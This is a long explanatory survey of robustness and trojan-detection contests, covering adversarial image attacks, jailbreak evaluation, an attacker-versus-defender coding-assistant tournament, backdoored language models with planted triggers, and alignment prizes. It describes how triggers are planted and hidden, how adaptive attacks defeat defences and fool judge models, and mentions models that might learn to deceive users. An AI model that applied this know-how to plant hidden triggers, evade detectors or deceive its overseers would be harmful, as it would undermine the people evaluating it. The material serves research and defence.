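Failed attacks do provide some evidence of robustness, and statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how much. If each attack independently has a probability p of working, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 and p = 1%, this is about 5%, so after 300 failures in a row a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit on p at that confidence level is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

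The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300, so it does not cover an attacker who studies the defence and looks for a way around it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and by the rule of three, supporting a claim of one in a billion would take about three billion tests with no failures. An attacker who finds one failing input can use it repeatedly.

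They also argue that this makes attackers useful even where no real enemy exists. A system is unlikely to fail by accident if a capable opponent has tried hard to make it fail and could not.

A mathematical proof of robustness avoids this problem but has drawbacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image models, lists one network with proven robustness on at least 32.24% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The best attack leaves it with 32.64%, so its true robustness must lie between those two numbers. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, less than half the rate of ordinary models. The proofs also depend on software that can have errors. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that researchers have found bugs in three established programs for verifying networks.

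### The image contests

In 2017 Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories at the time, organised a contest for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe how it worked. Some teams submitted programs that alter images, and others submitted programs that label images. The organisers ran 156 attacks against 107 defences on 5,000 photographs that the teams had never seen, with ε set at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps. The attack programs could not examine the defences or try things out on them. A defence's score was

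(1 / (|A| · N)) Σₐ Σₖ [ g(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

where |A| is the number of attacks, N the number of photographs, a(Iₖ) photograph k after attack a, and g the defence. The bracket is 1 if the defence gives the right label yₖ and 0 if it does not.

This score averages results across attacks, although the goal is robustness to the worst one. After the contest, the organisers also calculated how well each defence did against the attack that damaged it most.

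| Entry | Rank | Accuracy, average of all attacks | Accuracy, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The entry in 24th place had the best worst-case result, so it would have won if entries had been ranked by that measure. Even the last column probably overstates robustness, because it applies the same attack to every photograph. An attacker who could choose the best attack for each photograph would do at least as well, and probably better.

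The winning team, from Tsinghua University, had trained an extra network on 14 kinds of attack to clean up each image before it was classified (*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, 2017). Athalye and Carlini then tested the published version with full access to its code and weights (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2018). Using only existing techniques and a perturbation limit (ε) of 4 steps, the smallest in the contest, they reduced its accuracy to 0%.

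The winners had claimed protection only against attackers who don't know that the defence is there. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider that there might be one. Kurakin and colleagues had themselves written that defences of this type fail against someone who knows about them, but can help when the attacker has no access. The 95% was therefore a real result, but against a much weaker attacker than the word "robust" suggests.

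Also in 2017, a group at MIT led by Aleksander Mądry published a network for reading handwritten digits and invited everyone to attack it, at first without its weights and later with them. This defence held, with the best attacks reducing the network's accuracy to about 88%, only slightly below what the group had measured itself. The group had used adversarial training, which means altering images during training and teaching the model to label them correctly. Digits are an easy case, though, and the result covers only the kind of change that the rules allowed. Kurakin and colleagues point out that models trained this way may still fail on other changes that would not trouble a person, such as large changes to the background.

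The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge removed ε, the limit on how much an attacker could change an image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a model only had to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture as long as human judges agreed unanimously on what it showed. The model could decline to answer, but it had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. A single confident mistake would count as a break. Half the prize money would go to the first defence to survive 90 days with its code and weights public.

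The 90-day rule turned a negative goal into something a team could win. Meeting it would not have proved a defence robust, since 90 days without a successful attack mean little if few people are trying, and the prizes for individual attackers were small. The organisers planned to start with a warm-up against three fixed attacks and to open the full contest once defences could clearly beat those. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) described the contest as still running two years later. Nobody appears to have won the large prize.

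The RobustBench leaderboard is the most lasting of these efforts. Before it began, two of its founders had retested more than 50 published defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that need no tuning. According to Talluri's summary, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*RobustBench*, 2020) made AutoAttack the leaderboard's common test. They also invited outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular models, so that defences would not simply adapt to the standard test.

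Tailored attacks have changed the order at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. A 2024 method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. A modified attack lowered its score to 73.10%, and in April 2026 it ranked second to a model with 73.71%. MeanSparse also lost first place on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, when a tailored attack lowered its score from 44.78% to 42.25%. Lower on the CIFAR-10 list, another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and three published defences have robust accuracies below 0.3%, hardly better than a model with no defence.

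However, tailored attacks have taken more than one percentage point off only four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models. Perhaps nobody has tried very hard to attack the rest. Still, the long-term improvement looks real. The MIT group's CIFAR-10 model from 2018 now has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, so the best score has risen by almost 30 points. Most of the leading models still use adversarial training, with larger networks and far more data (the top model's training data included 300 million synthetic images).

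That is lasting progress, but it has been slow for such a small problem. An attacker limited to barely visible changes can still defeat the best model on about a quarter of the pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) shows that robust models also lose accuracy on ordinary pictures. The best ordinary models label 99.5% of CIFAR-10 correctly, whereas the 98 robust ones average about 87.5%. Part of this gap is due to the robust models' older network designs, but they still score an average of 7.6 points lower than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. None of the 98 is newer than 2024.

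Researchers disagree about whether the leaderboard measures anything useful. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard attack is unrealistically strong and that simple detectors catch almost all of its alterations. But a detector is itself a defence, and an attacker who knows about it can try to fool the detector and the model together. Evtimov and colleagues have a better objection. They examined machine-learning systems used by millions of people and found that real attackers rarely have the means to make tiny changes to an image's colour values, and have no reason to limit themselves to such changes. Carlini and colleagues accept that the problem is artificial but consider it a useful minimum test, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Talluri cites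 a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which the worst-case results were below random guessing.

### Language models

Since then, much of the field has moved from image classifiers to language models. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this shift has made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their main example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse.

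Each part of the formula for worst-case loss is hard to apply to language models. For image classifiers, the loss L was whether the label was wrong, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and people who aren't experts in a subject struggle to judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. The limit ε made sense for images because a large enough change turns a cat into a dog, and then "dog" is the right answer. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the input was, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may type. If a model's weights are public, the attacker can also retrain it.

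The maximum is also harder to approximate for text than for images. In an image, a program can calculate which small change to each colour value will do the most damage, and repeat the calculation until the model fails. Text is made of separate words, so it can't be changed in such small steps. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find worse failures than automatic searches do. This also hurts defenders, because adversarial training needs many strong attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to particular published defences for language models can get past them.

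Evaluation often relies on a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge can be wrong, and attackers can fool it. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does may score almost perfectly while missing every harmful answer that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also score as perfectly safe, so the evaluator has to measure usefulness too, and there is no single test for that. Companies may also update their models without notice, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. The paper finds similar problems in other areas, including trojans and the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model.

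Rando and colleagues consider four opposing views. Some researchers think the new problems look harder only because the field is finally working on real security instead of toy problems. Rando and colleagues largely agree, but recommend that work meant to advance scientific understanding return to small, well-defined problems, where people can at least tell whether they are improving. Other researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to defend against than altered images, because a model has to avoid certain content in every context and needn't judge when it is appropriate. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take countless forms, which makes it very hard to check that a model never reveals it.

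A more practical view is that several layers of protection, some of them secret, may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users but worry that secrecy prevents outsiders from testing them properly. They also accept that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones in the average case, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

How much a fall in robustness scores matters depends on the harm. Evtimov and colleagues borrow an idea from computer security, where the usual aim is to make an attack take more effort or money than it is worth. By that standard, it is a gain if a jailbreak that used to take a minute now takes an expert a week, even though the worst-case score is still zero. The standard would be a poor one for harms that society cannot tolerate even once.

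### Scoring attackers and defenders against each other

If a score depends on who is attacking, organisers can make the attackers compete too. Some now pay crowds of people to attack models. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that used programs on both sides. Five university teams built coding assistants from the same Amazon model, and five others built programs that tried to get the assistants to misbehave through conversation. In each tournament, every attacker had 200 conversations with every defender, or 5,000 in all, without knowing which team it faced.

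An attacker won a conversation if the assistant wrote Python code with a security flaw, which a program checked for, or helped with a cyberattack, which a panel of three human experts decided by majority. To discourage repetition, the organisers multiplied an attacker's success rate by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were. To discourage blanket refusal, they tested each assistant on harmless requests and calculated

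final score = (% of attacks blocked) × (usefulness / 100)⁴

where usefulness is a percentage of the original model's performance, with a maximum of 100. The fourth power makes this severe. In the first tournament one assistant blocked 87.1% of attacks, but its usefulness had dropped to 74.66, so its final score was 27.06. An assistant that blocked only 50.3% and stayed fully useful finished ahead of it.

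The table adds up the published results for all five defenders.

| Tournament | Conversations with insecure code | Conversations with help for a cyberattack | Average % blocked | Average usefulness | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 967 | 587 | 68.8 | 89.8 | 48.1 |
| Second | 1,378 | 237 | 67.3 | 97.1 | 59.9 |
| Third | 1,039 | 178 | 73.2 | 98.4 | 69.4 |

Sahai and colleagues conclude that the assistants became safer with each tournament, though the share of attacks blocked rose by only four or five points. The final scores rose a lot, mainly because the teams stopped sacrificing usefulness. The small rise in blocked attacks probably understates the defenders' progress, because the attackers were also improving and, from the second tournament on, had 200 unscored practice conversations with each defender. The assistants' help with cyberattacks fell by more than two-thirds,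 but they wrote insecure code about as often at the end as at the start. An assistant can learn to refuse a malicious request, but to avoid writing insecure code it has to become a better programmer, which is closer to a capability than to a safeguard.

As in 2017, average scores hid the worst case. In the third tournament, the second-placed assistant blocked 82.9% of attacks. Four of the five attackers succeeded in at most 18% of their conversations with it, but the fifth succeeded in 65.5%. If the organisers had ranked each assistant by its results against its most successful attacker, the third-placed assistant would have won and the second-placed one would have come fourth.

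Rankings also changed a lot from one tournament to the next. Sahai and colleagues think this was because defenders trained on the attacks that had just beaten them. Doing well in one round therefore showed opponents how to stop an attacker in the next, which gave attackers a reason to save their best ideas for later. Sahai and colleagues suggest more frequent tournaments, with rankings based on several rounds.

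For the final, the organisers added eight expert judges, who attacked the assistants by hand and reviewed a sample of the automatic attacks. The Czech Technical University's team entered the final first among the defenders and finished second, behind the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. A team member told AIC FEE CTU, the university's AI centre, that the judges helped make up for the limits of automatic evaluation. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Purdue University placed first among the attackers.

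The organisers had also struggled to write new tests of usefulness as quickly as the attackers changed their methods, and recommended making this part of the attackers' job. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the next edition adopted this recommendation by requiring attacking teams to also build simulated ordinary users. Teams earn points for how human these users seem and how useful the resulting software is. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six tournament rounds between March and August 2026, compared with three before the 2025 final.

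## Trojan detection contests and the limits of planted faults

Trojan contest organisers plant the fault themselves, so they know the right answer and can score entries against it, much as CASP's assessors score predictions against measured protein shapes. In a robustness contest, nobody knows every input that will make a model fail, so organisers can only report the failures attackers have found so far.

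Ordinary misbehaviour comes with no list of known faults to check an audit against. An auditor can test a suspect input by running the model, but one who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. When organisers plant the faults, they can count how many an auditor misses. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar reason for building the contest around trojans. Looking for an unfamiliar trigger is much like looking for an unknown bug, except that the organisers can tell whether an entrant's explanation is correct.

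### Planting a trojan and scoring the search

The usual way to plant a trojan is to tamper with the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on IARPA's TrojAI programme, describes how the programme's testers did this. In early rounds they pasted a small coloured polygon onto some pictures of a traffic sign, changed the labels of those pictures and trained a model on the mixture. The model learned to read ordinary signs correctly and to misread that one sign when it carried the polygon. The testers often pasted polygons onto other signs too and left those labels correct, so that the model would not react to just any polygon.

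A detector then gives each model a number, which is higher the more likely the model is to contain a trojan. The usual score for these numbers is the ROC-AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one:

ROC-AUC = (pairs in the right order) / (trojaned models × clean models)

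where each pair consists of one trojaned and one clean model, and a tie counts as half.

Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three models with trojans, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two clean models. There are six ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one, and the trojaned model scores higher in all but one of them (0.4 against 0.6). The ROC-AUC is the fraction of pairs in the right order, which is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an ROC-AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

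Because only the ranking matters, nobody has to choose a cut-off score above which a model counts as trojaned, but someone deciding whether to use a particular model needs one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector in the example catches two of the three trojans and raises one false alarm.

False alarms also matter more outside a contest. About half of TrojAI's models had trojans. If only one in 1,000 models on a download site has one, and a detector catches 95% of trojans but wrongly flags 5% of clean models, about 98% of the models it flags will be clean.

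### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a trojan in a model's weights, without running the model. A team typically collects many clean and trojaned models, calculates summary figures for each layer of weights, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. Swapping two neurons within a layer changes the order of the weights but not what the network does, so sorting the weights first helps. The method is fast. According to Reese and colleagues, it works best on small models when similar ones are available for comparison, and gets much worse on large models, where a trojan's traces are tiny compared with everything else.

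Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour. For an image classifier, the detector picks a label and searches for a small patch that makes the model give that label to any picture. It starts with an arbitrary patch and improves it step by step, much as an attack on an image classifier does. It repeats this for every label and flags any label that needs an unusually small patch. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as models grew.

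The search relies on assumptions about what a trigger looks like. TrojAI's testers exploited those assumptions by planting triggers that tinted the whole picture, like a photo filter, leaving no compact patch to find. A search can also raise a false alarm on a clean model by finding an adversarial example that nobody planted.

### The Trojan Detection Challenges

In 2022 most published detectors did well on standard trojans, but some evidence suggested that attackers could make trojans much harder to detect. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest at the NeurIPS conference meant to test this. The organisers trained 8,000 small image classifiers. To make the trojans hard to find, they started from clean networks and trained the trojaned ones to stay similar to them.

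| Task | Score | Best existing method | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling trojaned networks from clean ones | ROC-AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Naming the label that the trigger produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locating the trigger in the picture | Overlap with the true patch | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detecting an entrant's trojans in the final | ROC-AUC | 0.603 | 1.000 |

Overlap here means the area that the predicted and true patches share, divided by the area that either of them covers.

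In a separate track, entrants tried to plant trojans that would escape detection. Each team submitted 200 networks for reading handwritten digits, with trojans that had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on the networks and scored each team by the highest ROC-AUC any detector achieved, so lower was better. Standard trojans scored 0.941, while the leading entries scored between 0.493 and 0.542, where detection was close to chance.

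This scoring rule was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing a detector's ROC-AUC below 0.5. A detector that scores 0.3 is as informative as one that scores 0.7, since anyone can reverse its ranking. Even after correcting for this, Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning trojans beat the organisers' own.

For the final, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to plant trojans in new networks. Existing detectors did badly, as expected, but two teams built new ones that ranked every network correctly. Adaptation had defeated many robustness defences, but here it helped the defenders because they moved last. The contest then ended, so nobody knows whether the attackers could have evaded the new detectors.

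The winning methods were surprisingly simple. The team that won the main detection track used little more than summary statistics of each layer's weights for three of the four types of network. Mazeika and colleagues see this as good news because it suggests that it is hard to plant a trojan without leaving detectable traces in the weights. But entrants in that track had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, with trojans planted in the same way as those in the test, while someone who downloads a single model has no such examples. Only 70 of the 193 registered teams submitted anything, and *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a later contest run with the European Space Agency, counts at most 18 in the detection task.

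The 2023 edition moved to language models and asked entrants for the triggers themselves. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. One trigger was an innocent-looking sentence about investing in a company called Magic Leap that made the model respond with a damaging computer command. Entrants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

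The final score was the average of two measures. One, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measured how well the submitted triggers made the model produce the harmful outputs. The other was recall, the similarity between the submitted triggers and the planted ones:

recall = average over planted triggers y of [ max over guesses x of BLEU(x, y) ]

where BLEU is a standard measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share. (The organisers calculated this for each output and then averaged across outputs.)

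One winning team scored 0.987 for attack success but only 0.167 for recall. Sentences picked at random from similar text would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall, because they share a few words with the planted triggers by chance. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) write that nobody found the intended triggers, even though their own team could force every harmful output. The team used an improved version of a method that repeatedly swaps single words or word fragments for ones that make the output more likely. Tuning cut the average time per output from 120 seconds to 17.

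The models contained many other strings that worked as well as the planted triggers or better. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting their search at known planted triggers, where it would stay if the trigger were the best solution nearby. The search stayed only about a third of the time in the final version of the smaller model, and only 5.5% of the time in an earlier practice version, so it would usually have moved away from a planted trigger even if it had found one.

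How bad this result is depends on the purpose of the search. Finding out what an attacker did to the model requires the planted trigger, but anyone trying to prevent the harmful output has to worry about every string that produces it, because the accidental ones are just as dangerous. The contest averaged recall of the planted triggers and attack success into one score. Hardly anyone could beat chance on recall, so attack success made up most of the leading scores. A later contest on models that write code used the same two measures, according to *MLRC-Bench* (2025).

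Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real defender would have a harder task, because an attacker would not supply a list of harmful outputs, a set of sample triggers or the model from before the tampering. They add that detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the trigger, but the 2023 contest did not test that.

### The two SaTML contests of 2024

SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted two trojan contests in 2024. Casper and colleagues ran the one on images, which tested whether tools for explaining a network could help people find its faults. All entrants worked on the same ImageNet classifier with 16 planted trojans. Four had a small patch as their trigger, four a visual style such as wood grain, and eight an ordinary object such as a fork. The organisers published 12 of the triggers and kept four secret.

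For the published trojans, each team produced pictures or captions meant to reveal the trigger. The organisers showed these to 100 online workers, who chose the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best earlier method had reached 49%, and one team beat that. Two of the five entries also identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

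Almost everyone failed on the style triggers. Reese and colleagues give detailed results for one entry, from Carnegie Mellon University. Using that entry's pictures, 92% of the workers recognised a clownfish patch and 85% recognised the fork, but only 5% recognised elephant skin or wood grain, which is worse than guessing. The elephant-skin trojan worked on every picture it was tested on and the fork trojan on only 31%, so in this case the more reliable trojan was much harder to explain.

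*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the other SaTML contest, which offered $7,000 in prizes and drew 12 valid entries. The organisers poisoned five copies of Meta's Llama 2, a language model, during the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In each copy, adding a secret word or phrase to any request switched off the refusals. Entrants had to find the phrase, and a second model scored how harmful the answers became.

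Entrants came close to the planted triggers. One found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The planted triggers scored a total of −37.7 across all five models, compared with −33.4 for the winning entry and 12.0 for the models without triggers, where lower scores mean more harmful answers. For one model, the winners found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger and shared no word fragment with it.

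The two best entries exploited how the organisers had made the models. All five started as the same model and received different triggers, so the word fragments whose internal representations differed most between copies probably belonged to a trigger. For four of the models, comparing the copies cut the winners' list of candidates from about 32,000 fragments to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model that differ in this way, and call for methods that don't need them.

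### TrojAI

TrojAI was the largest of these efforts by far. It began in 2020, expanded in 2022 and covered image recognition, language, game-playing agents and malware detection. The testers built 19,264 models for its rounds. Several research teams had contracts to build detectors, and a public leaderboard was open to others, though fewer joined than IARPA had hoped.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the test models hidden from the teams. Each team packed its detector into a single file with all the software it needed. NIST ran the file on the models in a virtual machine with no network connection, then returned the results. Reese and colleagues explain that if teams had been given the test models, people could have solved some of the cases by hand, and the programme wanted detectors that work automatically. Research code tends to need its author's help to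 run, so teams spent time making theirs run unattended.

Hiding the test models stopped teams from memorising the answers but did not prevent overfitting, because teams could still tune their detectors to features of a particular round, such as the kind of trigger or the way the testers had trained the models. Reese and colleagues call this a constant challenge. In their analysis, many detectors worked well across different network designs and source data but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text and took a lot of work to adapt. Later in the programme, teams got better at reusing earlier rounds.

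Some detectors may have picked up side effects of planting the trojans. In one language-model round, a trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The model was trained on this phrase so often during tampering that it tended to complete it after the word "mercury" alone, which made the trojan very easy to find. The testers later changed their method.

Researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise trojan behaviour from the internal activity of models from the same round. The classifiers' average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the harmful response had always followed the trigger immediately in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. The position of the response affected detection more than how reliably the trojan worked.

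In these contests, a model counts as "clean" if nobody planted a trojan in it. It may still have learned a bad shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. A detector that flags a model because of one has found a real fault, but the contest scores it as a false alarm.

The testers tried to limit the problem by making clean models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could, and teams added filters to their detectors. The final report is not quite consistent about how well this worked. In one passage it says the programme overcame the problem with statistical techniques and by testing suspicious patches directly. Elsewhere it describes false positives as a persistent challenge and lists telling natural weaknesses from planted ones as an open research problem.

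A trojan usually had to work nearly every time to enter the official tests, but an attacker may not need that much reliability. If a trojan works 30% of the time, an attacker who can try it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers therefore ran existing detectors on models that had failed the programme's entry requirements because their trojans were too unreliable.

In a round on answering questions about a text, this made little difference, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05 across all the teams' submissions. The results were very different in the language-model round of April 2024. Every trojan in the official test had to work at least 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC. On 12 models with less reliable trojans, the four detectors' results varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance.

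The official test in that round had only 12 models. If half of them had trojans, a detector that ranked them at random would get a perfect score about once in 924 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the four perfect scores. But 12 models can't represent many ways of planting a trojan, and a detector can rely on a clue that happens to hold for all of them. The question-answering round had 240 test models, which may partly explain why its detectors held up better.

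Small test sets are hard to avoid with large models because each test case is an entire model that someone has to train. TrojAI's first image round used 1,200 models that took up 123 gigabytes, while the April 2024 round used 24 models that took up 305 gigabytes.

In its final year, the programme also ran rounds on removing trojans. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can weaken a trojan but can't guarantee that it is gone. They describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

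### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three language models with trojans and invited the public to find the triggers. Its brief, quoted in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, defined a trigger as "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior". Each model was a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights, about 75 times the size of TrojAI's largest. Planting the trojans apparently took 20,000 GPU-hours, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Entrants could download all the weights and practise on a much smaller model.

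In March, an entrant, Adam Kruger, announced that he had solved all three. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports thousands of tests over six weeks. His main evidence came from asking each model to say "I hate you" 100 times. Each model normally refused but complied after a particular instruction, such as "Current date: October 2025" for the first model. Other months and years had no effect. Another participant congratulated him on completely solving the challenge.

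Jane Street announced the results on 12 May, and Kruger was wrong about every model. By his account of the firm's answers, the practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which about 15 of roughly 100 entrants found. The first main model's trigger was a starting position, written with dots and the letter O, for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. Three entrants found this trigger, which made the model work out the next position. Nobody fully identified the other two triggers, and Jane Street did not reveal them.

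The changes Kruger saw were real but unrelated to the trojans. He now thinks the models were adopting whatever role his instructions suggested. Jane Street reported that many entrants had made similar mistakes. For example, greeting the models with "hello claude" made them identify as Claude, Anthropic's model. In a passage that Kruger quotes, the firm calls this "a well documented behavior and not specific to our backdoors".

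Kruger had come close with another method. He compared the first model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 and looked for the word fragments most closely connected to the differences. The list included many dots and Os, but he dismissed them as noise and pursued the word "October" instead. Jane Street confirmed that this kind of comparison was one of three approaches that had worked.

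More careful controls did not solve the problem either. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes how another entrant changed one detail at a time. The first model wrote a login program that handled passwords insecurely when the line "Current year: 2025." was in its instructions. It wrote a safer one without the colon, or with 2026 as the year. The line was not the trigger, although its effect was repeatable and looked like a trojan. The entrant's best candidate trigger for the second model also worked on the first.

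### From planted faults to natural ones

Developers would like to use these methods to find misbehaviour that nobody planted. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), in which one team hides harmful behaviour in one of two models and another has to find it, notes that such behaviour can also emerge without anyone training it in. There are good reasons to doubt that success on planted trojans carries over to misbehaviour that emerges this way.

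Many of the best results depended on having something to compare the model with. Entrants in 2022 had labelled examples, the leading teams in the SaTML language contest had sister models, and solvers of Jane Street's first model could use the original DeepSeek-V3. If a model learns to deceive its users during ordinary training, there is no otherwise identical honest version. An earlier copy from the same training run would help, but it would also differ from the final model in thousands of harmless ways.

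A planted trojan is also clearly defined, because it produces one kind of behaviour in response to one kind of input. Organisers usually reject it if it works too rarely. Natural misbehaviour may be a vague tendency that appears in some conversations and not in others. The April 2024 results suggest that even a modest step towards this, using trojans that work less often, can defeat a detector that looked perfect.

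But natural faults, such as the bad shortcut about cows and grass, could also be easier to find than planted trojans, which attackers try to hide. Cryptographers have argued that some trojans may be impossible to detect, though Maloyan and colleagues note that published work has shown this only for toy models. A method that fails on a well-hidden trojan may still be useful for finding natural faults.

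There is still a strong case for starting with planted faults, which Casper and colleagues call a basic sanity check. If a tool can't help people notice that a spoon in an image makes a network label it a lawn mower, there is little reason to trust the tool to find faults that nobody has described. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which introduced the benchmark behind their contest, cautions that finding planted trojans is one source of evidence about a tool but not a sufficient measure of its value.

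Planted faults also reveal when an auditor is confident but wrong. Kruger had a repeatable effect, controls that seemed to support it and another participant's endorsement. He learned that he was wrong only because Jane Street knew the answer. An auditor who made the same mistake about a naturally trained model might never find out.

Trojans are also a threat in their own right. Companies often use models and training data from strangers, and Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of a language model's initial training data was enough for several kinds of attack to survive later safety training. A planted trojan is a direct example of this kind of attack, so the main question is whether organisers plant trojans as cleverly as a real attacker would.

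## Alignment prizes decided by judges

The organisers of the trojan contests knew the right answers because they had planted the trojans themselves. Organisers cannot do this when the question is how to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, so prizes on that question have depended on judges who read the entries and decide which ones deserve money.

*Progress and Prizes in AI Alignment*, a forum post from about 2016, explained why the usual kind of prize did not seem to suit alignment. Its model was the XPRIZE Foundation, whose competitions state what an entry has to do but not how, and whose competitors together often spend two to ten times the prize money. An honest competition of this kind needs very clear conditions, such as building the cheapest spaceship that can take three people to a height of 100 kilometres and fly again within two weeks. Nobody seemed close to writing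 such conditions for alignment, and the post ended by asking readers for ideas.

The organisers of four later prizes went ahead without them.

### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They put few limits on the topic. By the fourth round they were asking for publicly posted "technical, philosophical and strategic ideas for AI alignment", and they paid for the ones they liked best.

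Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* that the first round of the AI alignment prize drew so many good entries that they tripled the planned $5,000 in prize money. Mowshowitz and Slepnev again paid more than planned in the second round, $15,000 instead of $10,000, but entries dwindled after that.

| Round | Entries | Winners | Paid | Paid per entry |
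|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Part of the drop may come from how entries were counted, since Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted participants in the third round and allowed only one entry each in the fourth. But the drop is hard to explain by money alone, because the average payout per entry (last column) rose more than fivefold while interest fell.

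*Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019) announced the end of the prize. When readers asked why, one organiser replied that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries, and that a project that wasn't growing was no fun to run. One reader had felt discouraged in the second round because the winning entries looked too polished to compete with. Other readers had lost interest because the winners seemed to be people who would have done the work anyway.

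That last complaint had appeared earlier in the comments on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next*, where a reader saw no point in paying for a 67-page paper that was already under way. Another reader defended such awards in 2019, arguing that a prize changes what people work on only once they trust that it will still exist when they finish, which could easily take more than a year. The prize lasted 14 months, which was too short to test this argument.

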